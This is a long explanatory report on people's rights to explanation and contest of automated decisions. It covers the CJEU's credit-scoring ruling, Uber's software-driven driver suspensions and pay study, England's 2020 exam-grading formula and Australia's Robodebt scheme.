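Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use their rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could so neatly separate explaining a system from explaining its decisions, since a person who knows how a model works and what data went into it can often work out why it produced a given result. Until CK's case, it remained unclear in practice what specific information a credit agency had to provide, as heise online's *ECJ* reported.

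### What the Court required

The CJEU's ruling was close to Selbst and Powles's position. The judges noted that some language versions of the GDPR call for "useful" or "relevant" information where the English has "meaningful", and they treated these meanings as complementary. Their main argument was that Article 15 is meant to help people contest decisions. People can't do that properly without understanding what led to a decision, so the article gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result it produced in their case.

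The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the system does not excuse it from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough in CK's case, though it did not use the term.

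The word "actually" mattered most to CK because the phone company might have acted on a different result from the one she was shown. If the Vienna court confirmed this, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the result the company had used and why the two differed.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation for herself. The CJEU gave her less than the expert had recommended. Article 15 separately entitles her to her own data, which she can check, but she has no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores. Like Owen, she may never find out that an explanation is false. CK could point to a contradiction only because the company had disclosed a favourable score.

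If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case. Dun & Bradstreet could still keep some secrets, but it could no longer decide alone what counted as one.

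### What Austrian courts did next

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute itself (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). CK's case therefore went back to the court in Vienna, and the judgment's effects are easier to follow in other people's cases.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) describes a ruling of 28 May 2025 by the Federal Administrative Court against a credit agency that had denied making any automated decisions. The agency had also claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. The agency pleaded trade secrecy but never identified the secrets or submitted them to the judges, despite repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks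 to provide a proper explanation. The ruling came almost six and a half years after the complaint was made in December 2018.

The company that uses a score can owe an explanation too. Austria's data protection authority found that an energy supplier had failed to tell a customer whether it used automated decision-making and what the logic was (decision published by the privacy group noyb, 2025). The authority had written to the finance industry's trade body about CK's case within two weeks of the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In Germany, a regional court went into more detail than the CJEU had, holding that a credit agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy was no defence (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

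Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has since limited who is entitled to an explanation. On 11 June 2026 it overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company could use such scores to decide whether a customer might pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court had thought this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. The Supreme Administrative Court held that he was entitled to one only if the score was behind an actual decision that had significantly affected him, which the lower court had not established.

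This is a defensible reading of Article 15, since the article refers back to the decisions in Article 22. But it disadvantages people who don't know what has happened to them. A shop that removes "pay by invoice" from the checkout page is unlikely to mention a credit score. CK knew what to ask about because a company had openly refused her and told her why. The complainant in the May 2025 case, whose known scores were good, might have struggled to meet this test.

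### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will give some people a second route to an explanation. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a bank would still have to explain a refusal that a clerk had signed.

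The new right in Article 86 applies only when a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also covers only AI systems, and a fixed formula that gives equal weight to a few facts may not qualify as one. The EU has postponed its rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so for now people in CK's position depend on the GDPR. National regulators are still working out what the GDPR requires in such cases, and the Dutch authority has been working on guidance in 2026.

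Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules. British organisations can now make significant automated decisions about people without relying on one of the old exceptions, although the use of sensitive data such as health records is still tightly restricted. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, get human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which should include cases where an official merely approves whatever the software suggests. If Ruth's council worked that way, it would have to tell her. British courts may consider the CJEU's judgment in CK's case but don't have to follow it.

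### When a decision is wrong

Even a prompt and lawful explanation might not have got CK her phone contract. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the explanations researchers usually recommend don't give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. The argument begins by defining what makes a decision correct.

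Lena, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the "normatively correct" decision is to lend to her if she would repay. The bank cannot know this in advance, so it has to rely on probabilities. It considers a set of facts x, such as her income and debts, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those facts repays. The bank sets a threshold, here 0.8, based on how much risk it will accept. The "epistemically correct" decision is to lend if p(x) is above that threshold.

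The bank doesn't know p(x) either. Its actual decision depends on a model's estimate, p̂, and on a record of Lena's facts, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

| Decision | Rule | Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Lend if she would repay | She would, so lend |
| Epistemically correct | Lend if p(x) is above 0.8 | 0.86, so lend |
| Actual | Lend if p̂(x̃) is above 0.8 | 0.72, so refuse |

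Lena's refusal is wrong by both standards, but she can see only the last row, and perhaps not all of that. A decision can also meet one standard and fail the other. If 86 percent of people with her facts repay, lending to the other 14 percent is epistemically correct but still turns out badly. Applying either standard means accepting the bank's aims. Someone who thinks 0.8 is too strict, or that a bank should not consider an applicant's postcode, has an ethical objection, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside.

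### Why an explanation may point to the wrong error

Using a dataset of 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found a counterfactual in which their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. They had deliberately let the model grow too complex, and it was right only 68 percent of the time, slightly worse than approving everyone. Asking for 38 marks more doesn't make anyone a safer borrower, but a refused applicant who received this counterfactual would think they had found a way to get the loan.

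The applicant would have shown that the model treats two nearly identical applications differently. If the two deserve the same answer, one of the model's answers is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

The paper includes a simple example in which this happens. Each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend to those at 0.5 or above. The bank's model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Someone at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank refuses, but at 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52 and the bank would lend. The counterfactual reveals a real mistake, because the bank would wrongly lend to someone at 0.26, but the bank was right to refuse the person at 0.20.

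LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the applicant, can prove even less. Near x = 0.6, it would show the estimated chance of repayment falling as x rises, although the true chance goes up. The estimates there are clearly wrong, but they are all above 0.5 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.7, so the model being explained correctly approves everyone in that range.

These results assume that the applicant judges correctly what is odd, but applicants are often wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes go with unstable self-employment. Most models make some errors, so a bank could also admit that Lena had found one and still stand by its refusal. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy Article 15, but the bank could then comply with the law without sending Lena anything that proves her case.

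### Evidence that should change the decision

Lena has the clearest argument if her data is wrong. Suppose her record contains a missed payment by someone else with the same name, and removing it raises the model's estimate from 0.72 to 0.86. The bank must then either approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To make this argument, she has to see the data and find out what the model estimates from the corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people "what-if" access, which would let them try a limited number of inputs.

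Suppose instead that her data are right. The bank's model is one of many it could have built, because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the number used to start a random process. Models that differ only in such choices can be equally accurate overall and still give different decisions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Say the bank trains 100 of these models, and 40 approve Lena while 60 refuse her. At least 40 of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her.

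This is a weaker ground for reversal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The guaranteed error rate is the smaller of two shares that add up to 100 percent, so it cannot exceed 50 percent. It also describes the bank's way of building models and can't establish that this particular refusal was wrong. But if 40 equally good models would have approved her, her refusal depended heavily on chance, and that is a strong reason for someone to look at her application properly.

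Lena may also know something that the model never considered, such as that she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if it is enough to change the correct decision. They prove that if a bank predicts as well as its information allows, considering extra facts won't increase the number of wrong decisions it can expect to make. But the bank's model can't take the new fact as an input, so Lena must persuade a person that it matters enough to change the decision. She will probably have to negotiate, and the bank is in the stronger position.

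The paper argues that Europeans may already have a right to all this evidence under the GDPR, but some parts of the argument are stronger than others. Article 15 plainly covers Lena's own data, and if Article 22 lets her give her point of view, she can presumably mention her new job. The judgment in CK's case doesn't guarantee anyone access to a model, or a count of how many similar models disagree. For predictive multiplicity, the paper relies on recital 71, which asks organisations to minimise errors but isn't binding. That argument still has some support, because the CJEU drew on another part of the recital when it recognised the right to an explanation.

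### A lower bar

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026), Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals because they set a lower standard for them. In their view, information supports contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. The applicant who could have had 1,382 marks but not 1,344 would probably qualify for a review.

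They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out. Kenji, one of their invented applicants, would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer would rather send him the first counterfactual, but the second gives him grounds to demand a review, even if experience was the smaller change. Ruling out discrimination would also require testing combinations of features, because a model might reject a woman who is not white and change its answer only if both her sex and her race were different. With ten such features there are more than a thousand combinations.

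The two papers take similar positions on other errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debts or income wrongly. A counterfactual would alert her only if it happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio, so showing her the record is simpler. They also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as likely to develop chronic fatigue. Vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. A counterfactual about his diet would tell him which pattern the model had applied, but it is his diagnosis that shows the pattern doesn't fit him, much as Lena's new job might change the bank's view of her.

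Both papers conclude that a single counterfactual, chosen by the organisation whose decision is in dispute, is not enough. Both recommend letting people see their data and try out inputs of their own. Huang and Grote would limit the number of tries, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information. They would also provide case workers, as Vredenburgh proposed, since people may not know which of their circumstances matter.

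The papers differ more in their assumptions about the organisation. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that a bank will honour its own principles when someone shows it a mistake, while Huang and Grote expect it to have reasons to hide one. CK's experience fits the second view better, given how long Dun & Bradstreet resisted. But Huang and Grote's lower bar would help her less than it would help Owen. Where Article 22 applies to a contract like hers, she can ask for human intervention without first proving that anything went wrong. She still needs evidence that would change the reviewer's mind, and the best she had was a very good credit score from Dun & Bradstreet itself.

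## Uber drivers dismissed by software

Article 22 lets people like CK ask for a human to intervene, which helps only if that human can change the decision. Uber has argued for years with drivers, judges and regulators over whether its staff ever did more than approve its software's decisions. Drivers get their passengers through Uber's app, so they lose that income as soon as the company suspends or closes their account.

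### What drivers lost and what Uber told them

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to monitor drivers' behaviour and their ratings from passengers. If the software detected possible fraud, it suspended the account. Suspicious behaviour included taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and accepting a trip without meaning to complete it (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Low ratings could also lead to a suspension and, if they stayed low, to permanent closure of the account.

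Location data can show that a driver took a detour but not why. The driver may have been avoiding roadworks, or the passenger may have wanted to stop at a cash machine, and someone at Uber could have found out by asking.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), later found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber also gave them too little information about the reasons to understand or challenge the decisions (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*). Some drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam had received a notice saying that they had broken their contract by committing fraud, and nobody from the company had spoken to them. A driver who received such a notice could deny the fraud but wouldn't know which of several thousand trips to defend.

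### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began with 171 French drivers, led by Brahim Ben Ali. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain the data companies hold on them, worked with the drivers. According to its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), research that the association started revealed that Uber had automated the closures. The drivers took their complaint to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which submitted it to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL. The press release dates the complaint to 2019, but the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives 2020 and adds that the Ligue extended it in 2021. The case then moved to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

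The complaint has led to three fines. In December 2023 the AP fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly. One failing, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), was that Uber offered its guidance notes to drivers only in English. In July 2024 the AP fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. The decision on suspensions and closures, dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later, set the third fine at €824,990,000.

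The AP found that no human had taken part in suspending drivers for suspected fraud, or in suspending or permanently removing them for low ratings. Because these decisions cost drivers their income, Uber broke the GDPR's ban on significant decisions made solely by software. The AP also found that Uber had broken its duty to inform drivers about automated decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent account closures, and that drivers can contest its decisions. It also says it ended the practices years ago, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), and the AP accepts that the violations have stopped.

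Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it removed 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the AP has published no count of its own. Outsiders therefore can't judge how common the harm was. They can't infer it from the size of the fine either, because the AP based the fine on Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85 percent of its worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

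Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The appeals could take several more years. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek money for them.

A driver whom Uber suspended in mid-2018, soon after the GDPR took effect, waited about eight years for the AP to rule that this was illegal. A driver suspended at the very end of 2022 waited more than three and a half years. The CNIL and the AP together took about six years, counting from 2020. Uber had already stopped the practice, so the fine can't have protected any of these drivers, although the investigation may have pushed the company to change.

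### Human review in name only

A separate group of drivers got an answer sooner by going to court. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments against Uber and Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data, supported the drivers.

In the case about closed accounts, Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud, and two employees on its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. If that review was real, the closures were not "solely" automated and Article 22 did not apply. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports that the lower court accepted this argument but the Court of Appeal rejected it.

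The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it failed to show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The judges had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after a suspension and used those conversations to decide whether to close their accounts.

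Requiring two employees to agree is a weaker safeguard if they see only the data the software used and never hear from the driver, because they then have little reason to reject its result. Uber could have made a much better case by showing how many drivers the software had flagged and the reviewers had cleared. How often that happened may also matter in Uber's appeal against the fine, because the company still says that a human decided every permanent closure.

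The court ordered Uber to let drivers see the personal data behind the closures so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. In a companion case, Uber had answered drivers' requests for their data with a general description in a PDF. The judges gave Uber a month to provide access to the data, and held that a PDF is not a structured, machine-readable format (WageIndicator's *April 2023* also covers this judgment). Such a format makes it much easier to compare thousands of trips.

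The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay in giving the drivers their information.

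### What 258 drivers found by pooling their data

The law gives each driver a right to access their own data. Worker Info Exchange has used this right collectively by requesting many drivers' files and combining them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses such files to study how Uber pays drivers in Britain, where similar access rights apply. The study, led from the University of Oxford, covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

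Uber originally charged passengers by time and distance and took a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and probably extended it across Britain by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so Uber's share varies. Uber also stopped including the passenger's fare in drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Around the end of 2024 it began showing drivers its average share for the week, but still not its share of each trip.

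The fares were in the files that Uber had to hand over. Each driver's data arrived in 40 to 45 files, and trips had no identification number, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time. They checked their reading of the data with drivers and held a workshop where 15 drivers discussed early charts and helped choose what to measure.

The researchers calculated hourly pay, before costs such as fuel and insurance, using two definitions of working time. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger and carrying them. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in to the app and waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021.

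| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share for the median driver | 25% | 29% |
| Fares left after drivers' pay, per hour driven | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after and allow for inflation. Hourly pay fell by about 14 percent including waiting time and by 3 percent excluding it. The two figures differ because drivers were spending longer waiting for jobs. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

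Uber had said that its share was stable on average, and the study found the same. But Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips, so its share of all the money passengers pay is higher than its average share per trip. If it takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34 percent. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

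Part of the 38 percent increase from £8.47 to £11.70 may have nothing to do with dynamic pricing. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, much of it during the pandemic, because the fare data for the following year were unusable. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting this comparison for inflation, and British prices rose sharply between the two periods.

The study's claim that pay became less predictable is weaker still. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested how well the models predicted pay in another year. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers conclude that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. But a model trained on 2017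 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. If the old patterns had disappeared, those models should have failed too, so something odd in the 2022 data may explain part of the result.

The drivers were also volunteers from a British workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period, so the study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. It gives stronger evidence about how Uber divides each fare.

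Uber responded that it did not recognise the figures, as TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports. It said British drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours, and a weekly average does not show the difference between cheap and expensive trips.

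### Why one driver could not have found this

Suppose Uber explained one offer to a driver fully and honestly, saying that the trip paid £14 because of the distance, the time of day and the chance that the passenger would cancel. The driver could check some of this but still wouldn't know whether Uber was paying drivers less than it had the year before.

A driver with his complete file could find out more. It might cover several thousand trips, enough for him to notice that Uber took a larger share when the fare was high. But if his hourly pay had fallen, he couldn't tell whether other drivers' pay had fallen too or whether he had been working at bad times. And any of the 21 drivers whose pay rose could have concluded from his own file that dynamic pricing was good for drivers.

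Drivers also have theories they can't test alone. One at the workshop wondered whether the software ignored him after he turned down two jobs, and said this worry led him to accept the next one. In the pooled data, drivers whose pay held up had accepted slightly more of the jobs they were offered. The difference was small and doesn't prove that Uber's software penalizes refusals, but it gives drivers a specific question to ask.

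Pooling takes a lot of work, however. Worker Info Exchange had to recruit drivers, get their written permission, look after sensitive records of their movements, and often complain to regulators or use lawyers before Uber answered. Binns and colleagues say they could not have done the study without Worker Info Exchange.

Pooled data have since become evidence in a Dutch class action about pay. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, accuses Uber of breaking Article 22 by letting software set pay and allocate trips. The claim covers drivers in seven countries, including Britain. The foundation bringing it hired the consultancy Oxera to estimate losses using data from access requests. Oxera provisionally estimates that 66.7 percent of the British drivers in its data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and that 48 percent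 of the Dutch drivers did, by an average of €7,508. These estimates come from the claimants' side, and they imply that about half the Dutch drivers did not lose income.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers and their representatives rights that these drivers had to fight for or did not have. It covers software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one, so a platform can't avoid its transparency rules by having an employee approve the result. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker its reasons in writing and review the decision if the worker asks. These protections apply to self-employed people as well as employees.

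Platforms must also describe their automated systems to workers' representatives, and large platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives understand the systems. Platforms must let workers contact one another through the platform, and must not monitor their messages. That should make it easier to organise a study like the British one, since drivers have no shared workplace and first have to find each other.

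Privacy International, a campaign group, wants platforms to go further. In *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter from January 2025, it and 11 other organisations asked Uber, Deliveroo and Just Eat Takeaway to let workers, their representatives and public interest groups test the algorithms. Its more detailed proposals, published in March 2026 as *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, would also have companies disclose how much authority and what training their human reviewers have. Both sets of proposals would help outsiders spot a review like the one in Kraków.

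EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+ reported in late August that this work was still under way. The directive does not apply in Britain, so the 258 drivers in the Oxford study must still rely on requests for their own data.

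## Simple rules that still did harm: English exam grades and Australian welfare debts

A rule can be simple enough to work out by hand and still harm hundreds of thousands of people. In England in 2020, a formula lowered students' exam grades. In Australia between 2015 and 2019, a calculation led the government to bill welfare recipients for money they did not owe. Neither had the complexity that Burrell listed as a source of opacity, so nobody needed interpretability research to understand them. The British government dropped its formula after four days, but the Australian government used its calculation for more than four years.

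### Grades without exams

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. They included A-levels, which English students usually take at 18 and which universities use to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students.

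Ofqual had good reasons not to use the teachers' grades unadjusted. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), those grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools also graded more generously than others, which was unfair to students with cautious teachers.

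The exam boards therefore used a formula to standardise the grades. For each subject at each school, it predicted how many students would get each grade, based on the school's past results, adjusted for how this year's students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students. The boards then gave out the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

Priya, an invented student, is ranked seventh in a chemistry class of 20. This is a simplified version of what happens to her class.

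| Grade | Teachers' proposal | Past results, scaled to 20 students | Final result after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Priya's class did slightly better in earlier exams than previous classes, so the formula allows one more A and one fewer C than the school's past results would suggest. Her teachers proposed an A for her, but the five highest grades go to the students ranked above her, and she gets a B. To get an A, she would have had to rank fifth or attend a school with better past results. The teachers proposed a D for the student ranked last, who gets an E because about one in 20 earlier students got one.

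The formula lowers eight of the 20 grades, which is close to the national rate. About 39 percent of the A-level grades that students in England received on 13 August were lower than their teachers had proposed. In its summary, Ofqual instead emphasised that 96.4 percent of grades were the same as the teachers' or within one grade. That is true of every grade in Priya's class, including the eight that fell. Ofqual had used the same tolerance when it tested the formula on 2019 data. The formula came within one grade for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

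The formula gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, because no statistical method can reliably predict results for so few people. This was sensible, but it made students in small classes more likely to keep a generous grade. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students benefited more often.

### What students knew beforehand

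Ofqual consulted the public on its plans in the spring and received 12,623 responses, according to Ofqual (2020). By 27 July it had also published a film and a factsheet about the formula. In Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020), sent to schools that day, the chief regulator explained that Ofqual would not publish the precise details until results day, because some schools might otherwise work out their results early.

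Schools were not allowed to tell students their proposed grades or rankings before results day either. Afterwards Priya could ask for both and read exactly how the formula worked, but if the board had done its arithmetic correctly, she had almost no way to contest her B. A school could appeal if an exam board had applied the process wrongly, and Ofqual was preparing guidance on cases where a school's past results were poor evidence. Students could not challenge their teachers' grade or ranking, because Ofqual thought nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge.

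Students protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula. Each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), so Priya got her A.

The reversal did not prove that the teachers had been right, since Ofqual's evidence that many of their grades were too high was as good on 17 August as it had been on 13 August. Students whose teachers had been overcautious gained nothing from the change. An outline of the formula had been public for at least 17 days before the results, but this did not prevent the harm, and the government gave way only after students had their grades.

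### How an average creates a debt

Australia's welfare system adjusts many payments according to what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. It compared the income people had reported with their tax records. Those records gave earnings over a longer period, so the department's software turned yearly totals into fortnightly figures by dividing them evenly across the year.

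Dana, an invented claimant, is out of work and earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the year, and correctly receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight (all amounts are in Australian dollars). She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. In this example, a claimant can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

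Dana's tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software finds an overpayment of $5,525. Dana reported everything honestly and owes nothing.

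Averaging works when earnings never change, and it can work when they vary a little, because the errors cancel out. If Dana had claimed while earning $400 one fortnight and $600 the next, she would have lost $350 of benefit in total, the same as if she had earned $500 in both. Averaging fails when someone has fortnights with no work or stops claiming when they find a job, both of which are common among people who need unemployment benefits.

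### What recipients were told and what officials knew

In its early letters, the department asked people to confirm or correct the income in their tax records. It did not make clear that it might average this figure. Dana could truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000 and, by doing so, help create her own debt. To disprove the debt, she needed payslips or bank statements that might be several years old.

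Some people could not respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude certain vulnerable people or give them more help, but it did so inconsistently. It also passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention the penalties for not paying.

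The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reported. The government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that averaging was not consistent with social security law, which required the department to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight. An outside law firm gave similar advice in 2018, which officials left as a draft. Dana could not see the 2014 advice or the 2018 draft.

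She probably couldn't find out that other people had won their appeals either. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected income averaging in many cases, but it did not publish its first-level decisions. The department could accept each loss, cancel that person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. An appeal to the next level might have produced a public ruling, which the department had little reason to want.

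The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). That month the government announced that it would no longer base debts on averaged income alone. Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by Victoria Legal Aid, had taken her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded, and the court declared her debt unlawful.

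### From the court ruling to compensation

In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaging and settled a class action for $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the action, had twice been chased for a debt of more than $14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can demand documents and question witnesses, revealed much more about what officials had known. A new government set it up in August 2022, and it published its findings in July 2023. It obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She also found that a minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited figures for the debts' accuracy that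 he knew could not be right. Robert responded that he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme, as the Goulburn Post reported.

Lawyers also used the inquiry's findings to reopen the earlier settlement, which had included $112 million in compensation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 victims, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The payments, an average of about $3,800 each, were due before the end of 2026. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 may therefore have waited eleven years for full compensation.

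### Why one took four days and the other four years

England dropped its grading formula quickly partly because Ofqual had published it. Statisticians and journalists could explain on results day why a strong student at a historically weak school had lost a grade, and nobody could dismiss the pattern as a few isolated mistakes. But secrecy about the calculation can't explain why Robodebt continued for almost three years after the end of 2016, because its critics already understood the basic method by then.

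Students had several other advantages. Hundreds of thousands of them got their results on the same morning and could compare grades with classmates and teachers within hours. Universities were about to fill their places, so the government couldn't put off a decision for long. Results for GCSEs, the exams students take at 16, were due a week later and would have angered many more families. Parents, teachers and head teachers also took the students' side, including many who would ordinarily have supported the government.

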